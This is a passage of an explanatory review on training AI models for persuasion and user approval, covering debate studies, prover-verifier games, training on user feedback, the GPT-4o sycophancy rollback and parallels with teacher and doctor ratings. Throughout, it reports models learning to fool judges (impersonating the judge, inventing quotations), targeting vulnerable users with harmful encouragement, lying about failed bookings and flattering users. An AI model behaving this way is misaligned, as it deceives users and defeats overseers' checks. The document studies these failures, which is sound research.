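|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mostly by sampling up to 32 arguments and keeping the one that another model judged most convincing. This model had not seen the story or the right answer. AI judges chose the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, but less often as single advisers did.

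One reason is that persuasive tricks tend to cancel out in a debate. Suppose instead that a judge hears only one adviser, and accepts the adviser's answer 90% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If the adviser is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is (90 + 60) / 2 = 75%. Then the adviser learns a confident tone that multiplies the odds of acceptance by 2.25 in both cases. The acceptance rate rises from 90% to about 95% for right answers but from 40% to 60% for wrong ones, so the judge's accuracy falls to about 68%.

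In a debate, both sides can use the confident tone. Khan and colleagues rate debaters on the Elo scale used in chess. It works like the Bradley-Terry formula, except that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The odds depend only on the lead, so a trick that adds 100 points to both ratings doesn't change the judge's accuracy. Accuracy improves only if optimisation helps the right side more, as it did in their experiments. For instance, if the right side's lead grows from 50 to 100 points, accuracy rises from 57% to 64%. The formula doesn't guarantee that the lead will grow, and if the material favoured the wrong side, more persuasive debaters would make the judge less accurate.

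In this experiment, verified quotations gave whoever argued for the correct answer better evidence. The researchers told the judge to trust only quotations that a program had matched to the story. When they removed the quotations, the AI judge's accuracy fell, both in debates and with single advisers. When they kept the quotations and removed the arguments, its accuracy was higher than with quotations and arguments together. The researchers point out that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

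With a single adviser, human judges most often went wrong because they failed to draw out passages that counted against the adviser's answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote those passages, so the judge does not have to know what to ask for.

The debaters in this experiment had not been trained to win. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did train models to win and found the same improvement in judge accuracy. They found no link between a single adviser's persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy, whereas Khan and colleagues had found that accuracy fell as the adviser became more persuasive. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* suggests that the judges explain the difference. Khan and colleagues' AI judge believed the single adviser about 90% of the time, so the later study used a better calibrated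 one. The harm done by an unopposed adviser therefore depends partly on how gullible the judge is.

### Debate without hidden information

Much of the benefit in these experiments may have come from giving judges passages they had not read. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no private source. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over little-known scientific and technological developments, and people chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. The study's human experiments had 507 participants in total.

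Debate raised the accuracy of individual judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only modestly better than guessing. Many of them had started with a false belief about the topic. A single adviser, which Carro and colleagues used to imitate ordinary feedback training, did not help (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that decline was not statistically significant.

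*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. A strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, cutting the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

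These models had not trained against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether the benefit survives such training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the only source of reward. On its own, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. It began adding comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training nearly all its solutions contained them.

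In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned whatever share of the reward the solver did not. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This second result is more useful because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

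The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues capped its critiques at 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by not letting it reason, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. When the solver could reply, accuracy rose almost to its level with the stronger judge. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, further replies made no difference, perhaps because those critics had not learned to bluff.

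### Solutions that people can follow

Rewarding only correct answers can also make errors harder to catch. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew long, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than those the model wrote before training.

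The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using known answers.
2. The large model, the prover, receives instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that convince it.
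4. The next verifier trains on solutions from all earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as they had been before training, but they were correct less often than those of the model rewarded only for right answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model could avoid some of it by first solving the problem freely and then writing a separate explanation.

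Solutions that convinced the small verifier also tended to convince people. In a pilot study, which the researchers warn had design flaws, people found the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to reject than its earlier ones. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not make solutions easier to follow.

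Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, as ordinary feedback training does. They continued each round until fewer than a fifth of the prover's solutions were correct. After the verifier was retrained on the failures, the next round generally took longer to reach that point, but the pilot found no significant improvement in how well people could judge the solutions. The method that did help people relied on known answers, which developers lack for the questions where they most need help.

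### The cost of catching a falsehood

Whether training for persuasion lowers or raises accuracy seems to depend on whether the judge can catch a falsehood with reasonable effort. At two minutes each, the 22 claims in a highly persuasive political conversation would take 44 minutes to check, about five times as long as the average conversation lasted. When a program verifies quotations, the judge can see at a glance whether they are accurate. An opponent also reduces the work by pointing out which claim to check, as long as the judge can check the opponent's claims too.

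This explanation fits the results, but the studies also differ in their subjects, their judges and how hard they optimised for persuasion, so comparisons within a single study are better evidence. Khan and colleagues found that removing verified quotations lowered accuracy, and Kenton and colleagues found that weakening the judge made exploitation faster.

The usual way of collecting human preferences provides little of this help, because the two answers a rater compares do not respond to each other. Kenton and colleagues tried something similar by showing their AI judge two solutions side by side. The model learned to fool the judge even faster than when the judge saw one at a time.

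## Training on the approval of users

Developers value users' ratings because they are free and come from the people the product is for. Han, Chen and colleagues argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that paid annotators, who follow a company's guidelines, may not share everyday users' priorities. But the differences between users and annotators also leave more room for blind spots in users' ratings.

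A company can instruct its annotators to check facts or mark down flattery, but users can rate a response however they like. Annotators also tend to prefer responses that agree with them, but a user who asks about their own plan or quarrel often wants a particular answer. Users also rate advice right away, before they learn how it turned out.

A model can also tell users apart, because they reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. By contrast, a model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only errors that are common among annotators, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

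Rare errors become worth exploiting when a policy can recognise the users who make them. Suppose harmful encouragement earns +1 point from 2% of users and −1 from everyone else, while sensible advice earns 0. Encouraging everyone loses 0.96 points on average, but a policy that can recognise the 2% gains a point each time it encourages one of them. Even an imperfect cue is enough. If it picks out all of the 2% and one in a hundred of the others, encouraging everyone with that cue earns about a third of a point on average.

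### Simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

| Scenario | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
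|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The pleasant experience that followed if they took it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The model mostly behaved well before training, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

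In these runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy scenario more realistic by having only some users reward it. The model saw a short description of each user, which portrayed those who rewarded bad behaviour as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to advise the others properly. The result held when the two groups' descriptions differed in ways other than gullibility or dependence.

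The safeguards worked poorly:

- **Adding safety data.** The researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy scenario, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests.
- **Filtering the conversations.** A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it considered harmful before they could be used for training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about success and instead steered users away from booking. In the therapy scenario, it could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter.
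- **Testing afterwards.** Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. With 2% vulnerable users, any difference from the original model disappeared.

When the researchers let the trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. Those justifications may not reflect how it chose its answers, because training had not used written reasoning, and a learned association between certain descriptions and certain answers would produce the same targeting.

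The feedback in this study came from simulated users whom the researchers instructed to reward harm. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such users exist and the model can recognise them, but not how many real users would rate this way. Williams and colleagues reply that a very small share would be enough to produce the effect.

### Real reactions as a reward

Han and colleagues trained on reactions from real users of Meta's chatbot. Users can add a heart, or "Love" reaction, to a message, and they do so for about one in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict these hearts. They then combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million user prompts each.

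| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the drop from 1.53 to 1.28 means annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time. Users and annotators therefore rewarded somewhat different things.

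The extra hearts seem to have come mainly from a more cheerful tone. But users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye at every turn, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so training on hearts did little to reward accuracy.

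### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed the chatbot's memory of past conversations and used fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

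OpenAI's behaviour tests generally looked good before release, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users liked the new version in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reactions. It later called this "the wrong call".

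Press reports describe a clearer warning than OpenAI's own account, which says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it.

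On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let concerns about personality or deception block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

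The episode does not show how much the clicks contributed to the shift, because neither of OpenAI's two accounts includes a comparison with a version trained without them. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Users' approval also affected the outcome through the A/B test, which the company relied on when it decided to release the model. That decision would have favoured a version that users liked even if the new reward had had no effect. OpenAI did not suggest in either account that the model reasoned about its users.

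The episode is still strong evidence that users' approval can mislead an experienced developer. Users preferred a model that its developer withdrew within days, and the standard tests did not reveal the problem.

### Claims that stop following beliefs

Flattery is only one way to please a user. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied whether training for immediate user satisfaction makes a model indifferent to truth. They borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech intended to influence people without regard for whether it is true. Their Bullshit Index measures how loosely a model's claims follow its beliefs:

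BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here y is 1 if the model claims a statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false. The belief p is the probability the model gives to "true" in a separate multiple-choice question, and r is the correlation between p and y. An index of 0 means the claims follow the beliefs exactly, and an index of 1 means they are unrelated. A consistent liar would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs, but in reverse.

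For example, suppose a shopping assistant assigns a 90% probability to each of 50 products having a certain feature, and a 10% probability to each of another 50 having it. If it claims the feature for only the first 50, the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for 40 of the others, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67.

The main experiment used a shopping assistant of this kind. The user wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

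| What the assistant knew | Before feedback training | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285, and over 80% of the trained model's answers received the highest satisfaction rating. The model's measured beliefs stayed largely intact, whereas Wei and colleagues' prosecutor became worse at recognising its own fabrications. Training also changed which tactics most harmed buyers' decisions. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, became nearly twice as harmful.

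A high index does not show that a model intends to manipulate anyone, because a model that had only learned to say yes to shoppers would score close to 1. The shopping task also made the conflict between honesty and satisfaction unusually sharp. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, various kinds of misleading language increased by only 8% to 10%, and people hardly agreed about which answers contained them.

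### How flattery affects users' judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how people rate flattering answers and how those answers affect them. They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. On posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

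In three experiments, 2,405 Americans received an answer that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour in a conflict. In two of the experiments, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post, and in the third they discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. When the chatbot endorsed them, they also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

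Participants who discussed a real conflict with a supportive chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those whose chatbot criticised them, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts. Telling participants that an answer came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

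These comparisons probably overstate the appeal of flattery. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some participants may have disliked its harshness more than they enjoyed the other chatbot's support. The researchers did not include a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was right, so some participants who felt more justified may have been correct.

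Ratings from real users show a similar preference. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on conversations with Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", meaning that they might weaken a person's own judgement or control, received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The people who click may differ from those who don't, but a developer would train on the ratings of those who click.

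### How developers use user ratings now

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account. It describes 15 versions of the models behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward comes from the preferences of trained annotators. The researchers also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but judged these predictions too easy to exploit to be used as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

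They found several reasons for this. Users often give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so the prediction favours long answers over useful questions. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the prediction also favours flattery. A click may also reflect satisfaction with earlier messages rather than the one it is attached to. Meta therefore uses the predictions only to help rank sampled answers, and trains on the best ones.

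This limits the influence of users' approval but does not remove it. The annotators compare answers by how engaging they are, and Meta tests whether live users chat more with new versions. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. Over all 15 versions, the share of responses with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%.

OpenAI has not said how much weight it now gives to thumbs-up clicks. Three months after the rollback, it said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about how much time people spend using ChatGPT than about whether they accomplish what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

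However, return rates can have the same blind spot. Users came back more often to HH, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that flattered them. Some users also become attached to an agreeable model. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from users who found its successor cold, although only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the old model daily.

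Delaying the rating helps when users eventually discover the error. A traveller whose chatbot lied about booking a flight will find out by the day of the flight, and can then give it a lower rating. But when a chatbot wrongly sides with a user in a quarrel, the user may never learn that the advice was bad, and a later rating would probably be just as favourable.

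## Teachers and doctors judged by ratings

Students and patients have long rated their teachers and doctors, and researchers have compared those ratings with how the students and patients fared afterwards. Teachers and doctors also know their raters well, since every teacher was once a student and doctors learn at work what patients hope for and fear. If people who know their raters tend to exploit those raters' errors, it should show in these professions, where ratings can affect pay and careers.

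### Lessons that feel worse and teach more

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared how much 149 physics students at Harvard learned with how much they thought they had learned. The researchers randomly split the students in each of two courses into two groups for two classes. In the first class, one group listened to a polished lecture while the other tried to solve problems in small teams before the instructor showed the solutions. The groups swapped methods in the second class. Both methods used the same handouts and solutions, and the researcher who wrote the tests had not seen the teaching materials.

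Students who had tried the problems themselves scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test at the end of class, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, an average student would move up to about the 68th percentile on the test and down to about the 29th in perceived learning. Deslauriers and colleagues explain that students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly, while a fluent lecture gave them a false sense of understanding. This is a clear blind spot in the students' ratings. Students were assigned at random, so the result can't be explained by weaker students preferring lectures.

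Other students do not always make this mistake. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. They already had a degree and a year of medical training, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. The teacher matters too. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The paper links this gap to how instructors guide the work.

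### Ratings and results in later courses

A test at the end of a class cannot show what students remember a year later. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) measured this longer-term learning at the US Air Force Academy, using records of 10,534 students and 421 teachers. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in compulsory courses, so good students cannot seek out good teachers. All sections of introductory calculus take the same exams, and the professors divide the marking by question, so a lenient professor cannot raise only their own class's grades. Students must then take more advanced courses that build on calculus, whatever they thought of the first course.

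Professors' ratings had a positive rank correlation with their students' results in the calculus course (0.36) but a negative one with those students' results in later courses (−0.31). The professor who ranked last on later results ranked sixth in ratings and seventh on calculus results.

The professors saw the calculus exam in advance, so some may have spent more time on what it covered and less on what students would need afterwards, though Carrell and West write that they "can only speculate" about the cause. The evidence for a conflict between early and later results is weaker than the rankings suggest, because the study's direct estimate of the relationship between the two was not statistically significant. The evidence that higher ratings went with worse later results is somewhat stronger. That relationship was negative for all six rating questions they examined and significant at the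 5% level for three of them.

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Italy, which also assigned students to teachers at random. Teachers whose students did better in later courses tended to get lower ratings. Braga and colleagues estimate that the gap in later results between students of the best and worst teachers was about 43% of a standard deviation. They suggest that students rate how pleasant they found a course, and show as evidence that ratings also varied with the weather.

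### The case for student ratings

Defenders of student ratings rely mainly on studies of courses with many sections, in which different people teach the same material and all students take the same exam. If students can recognise good teaching, sections with better-rated teachers should do better on the exam. In 1981, Peter Cohen combined 68 such studies and found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and exam results. He concluded that students "do a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers", and later reviews treated this finding as settled.

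Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that small studies had misled Cohen. Most of the studies covered only a handful of sections. With five sections, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, while with 100 sections about 0.20 is enough. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will show very high correlations even if the true one is close to zero. Uttl and colleagues gathered 97 studies and estimated the correlation with and without correcting for this effect.

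| Studies included | Correlation between ratings and results | After correcting for small studies |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| The 34 that allowed for students' earlier ability | 0.16 | −0.06 |

A correlation of 0.12 means that ratings account for just over 1% of the variation in results between sections. The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its margin of error excludes anything close to Cohen's estimate.

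Even so, a correlation near zero would mean that ratings fail to identify good teachers, not that they favour bad ones. The stronger claim, that students mark down teaching with lasting benefits, depends on the two studies that followed students into later courses. Those studies are compatible with the multi-section studies, which used exams from the same course, because Carrell and West also found that ratings rose with results in the same course. Defenders of ratings can add that students are well placed to say whether a teacher was clear, fair or available. Uttl and colleagues accept that teachers may use ratings as private feedback, but object to using them to decide who gets hired or promoted.

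### Satisfied patients and their health

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known warning about patient ratings. It used a national survey of 51,946 American adults, who rated their healthcare overall and said how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. In the following year, the most satisfied quarter of patients had healthcare costs 8.8% higher than the least satisfied quarter. Among patients whose deaths the researchers could track, the most satisfied were 26% more likely to die than the least satisfied over an average of nearly four years.

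Doctors who agree to unnecessary tests and drugs might please their patients while exposing them to side effects. But seriously ill people may also depend more on their doctors, see them more often and feel more grateful. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for many measures of health. When they also left out patients with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, the extra risk rose to 44%, which counts against the simplest version of the second explanation.

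The same group, Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), studied the question again in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, with 92,952 people and a shorter follow-up. They added their adjustments one step at a time.

| Adjusted for | Odds of death, most satisfied quarter relative to least satisfied |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, income and other social factors | 0.91 (not significant) |
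| The above and patients' own reports of their health | 1.57 |
| All the above, smoking, chronic diseases and use of healthcare | 1.59 |

The association appeared only in women, and only after the researchers adjusted for patients' own ratings of their health. Jerant and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the characteristics of satisfied patients. For instance, a cheerful person with a serious illness might describe both their health and their doctor as good. An analysis that compares people who report the same health will match this patient with someone who is actually healthier, so satisfaction will look dangerous even if the doctor did nothing wrong.

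*Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (Xu, Buta and colleagues, 2015) gives other reasons for doubt. More than half of patients moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year, so a single rating is a poor measure of their care over several years. Of the five survey questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was significantly linked to mortality. Doctors presumably spend more time with very ill patients, so this link is weak evidence that doctors were giving in to harmful requests.

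A better test would compare doctors using one group of patients to measure care and another to measure satisfaction. Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, did this for 100,743 primary care professionals in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They measured how often each professional's patients received care with no clear benefit, such as scans for ordinary back pain, and took the ratings from a separate, much smaller sample of patients.

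Patients whose doctors' practices involved more unnecessary care did not give noticeably better ratings, so any doctors who ordered useless tests to win approval gained almost nothing by it. Across ten groups of professionals sorted by the amount of such care, average ratings differed by at most 0.058 points on a ten-point scale. The exception was waiting time, for which the group with the most unnecessary care scored 0.448 points lower than the group with the least.

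Many other studies find that better care tends to accompany higher patient ratings. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites a review of 55 studies by Doyle and colleagues, in which 77% found that better patient experience accompanied safer or more effective care and under 1% found the reverse. FierceHealthcare's *Link between patient satisfaction and better outcomes is stronger than experts thought* describes an analysis of more than 3,000 American hospitals, in which those with higher patient ratings also did better on measures such as readmissions. These studies cannot show that pleasing patients improves their health, since people who recover well have more reason to be pleased. But they make it unlikely that patients' approval usually conflicts with good medicine.

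### Antibiotics and painkillers

Good ratings and good care are most likely to conflict when patients want a drug that will not help them. Viruses cause most coughs and colds, and antibiotics do not work against viruses. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* reports that patients with such infections were more likely to give five stars after receiving an antibiotic. They were also more likely to do so after receiving any other prescription or after a longer visit, so they may have valued attention or some form of treatment more than the antibiotic. In a Chinese study, *Help-seeking and antibiotic prescribing for acute cough*, patients who received antibiotics had 2.8 times the odds of being more satisfied, although they did not recover significantly faster.

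Other studies find little or no gain in patient satisfaction when doctors prescribe antibiotics. In *Association of antibiotics with veteran visit satisfaction and antibiotic expectations*, American veterans who received an antibiotic had an average satisfaction score of 67.7, compared with 66.9 for those who did not, a difference well within the margin of error. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of patients with coughs in several countries, found that 95% were satisfied. Going without an antibiotic lowered satisfaction only among those who had hoped for one.

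Doctors in that study were also poor judges of their patients' satisfaction. They thought 93% of patients were satisfied, and 95% actually were. But they judged only 89% of patients correctly, about as many as if they had picked the 93% at random. The odds of an antibiotic prescription were 12 times higher when the doctor thought the patient wanted one, but only about twice as high when the patient actually expected one. Some doctors may therefore be prescribing antibiotics that patients neither need nor want.

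Doctors can often keep patients satisfied without prescribing antibiotics. A review, *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, found lower satisfaction at practices that prescribe few antibiotics, but also that patients value information and reassurance. In a trial of a programme to reduce prescribing, reported in *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care*, 76% of patients in the programme were at least very satisfied, compared with 63% in the control group.

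A larger dispute concerned painkillers. Medicare's hospital survey used to ask patients how well staff had controlled their pain, and the answers affected hospitals' payments. Critics feared that this encouraged hospitals to prescribe opioids. Medicare stopped counting the questions towards payments from the 2018 fiscal year, although it knew of no study that linked the scores to prescribing. It replaced them with questions about how staff talked about pain, then dropped those too in 2019. Opioid prescribing had been falling since 2012, so its continued decline during these years does not show that the questions had increased it.

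### Deliberate pleasing, drift and selection

Ratings that reward the wrong thing could affect teaching and medicine in several ways. Teachers and doctors might deliberately try to please their raters, or drift into habits that earn good ratings without thinking about it. Institutions might also keep and promote those who already please raters, which would change the profession even if no individual behaved differently.

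The evidence is strongest for teachers and doctors deliberately pleasing their raters, and much of it is self-reported. In surveys cited in the telemedicine study, healthcare providers gave fear of a poor rating as one reason for prescribing unnecessary antibiotics. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain. Deslauriers and colleagues cite a survey in which a third of instructors who tried active teaching went back to lectures, many because students complained. Some of these instructors may have thought the complaints were justified, in which case they had adopted their students' mistake rather than exploited it.

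There is much less evidence for unreflective drift. To show it, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and find that they moved towards what earns approval without intending to. Carrell and West's results, if anything, count against it. A given professor's effect on students barely changed from year to year. Students of more experienced professors did worse in the calculus course but better in later courses, although drift towards higher ratings should have produced the opposite. However, experienced professors also differed in rank and qualifications, and the study was not testing for drift.

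Selection by ratings is possible in both professions. According to Uttl and colleagues, North American colleges use student ratings to decide on hiring, firing and promotion. Fenton and colleagues note that some websites compare doctors by patient ratings alone, which could steer patients towards the most agreeable ones. But none of these studies tracks whether poorly rated teachers or doctors leave. At the Air Force Academy, students taught by associate and full professors did worse in the calculus course than those taught by lecturers, but better in later courses, so promotion there had not obviously favoured the kind of teaching that students rated highly.

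Selection by ratings would also do limited damage. Suppose a college kept only the better-rated half of its calculus professors, and ratings had the correlation of −0.31 with later results. The professors it kept would average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in ratings, and therefore about 0.25 below the mean in their effect on later results. Carrell and West estimate that a professor one standard deviation better than average raises students' later results by 0.05 standard deviations, so the policy would lower those results by a little over 0.01 standard deviations.

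### How far the comparison with AI training goes

The comparison is strongest for the raters' errors. Students rate a lesson before they know what they will remember, much as chatbot users rate advice before they act on it. Both groups can overrate what is easy to follow. The medical students' more accurate impressions suggest that knowledgeable raters make fewer such errors, which is why AI developers sometimes pay for expert annotators.

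The comparison is much weaker for the next step, learning from the ratings, because people receive very little feedback. An Air Force Academy professor in Carrell and West's data taught about seven classes of 20 students, and so received at most about 140 ratings, each covering a whole term. Sanghavi and colleagues had only two to three survey responses per doctor. If individual ratings vary by about 1.5 points (an invented but plausible figure), an average of three has a standard error of nearly 0.9 points. No doctor could use such scores to detect a difference of 0.058. By contrast, Lyu and colleagues' small language model received separate scores for 76,800 answers in a single run, enough for blind selection to find a judge's weaknesses.

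People make up for scarce feedback by reasoning about it. A lecturer can learn from one angry student what a thousand numerical scores would not show, so deliberately trying to please raters probably matters more in people than it has to in a model. But reasoning from so little evidence can go wrong, as it did for the doctors who overestimated their patients' wish for antibiotics. Regular, detailed feedback might have corrected them. A model in training, by contrast, loses reward when its outputs rest on a wrong assumption about its raters.

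Ratings also carry less weight for people than for AI models trained on feedback. In the 2014 fiscal year, patient surveys made up 30% of the score that Medicare used to adjust hospitals' payments, but only 1.25% of those payments was at stake. Teachers and doctors also answer to colleagues, professional bodies and their own standards. A doctor who raises a patient's drinking or drug use may lose a few points on a survey, but most doctors would consider avoiding the subject a failure to do their job. In feedback training, the reward directly changes the model, including any tendency it had to put honesty first.
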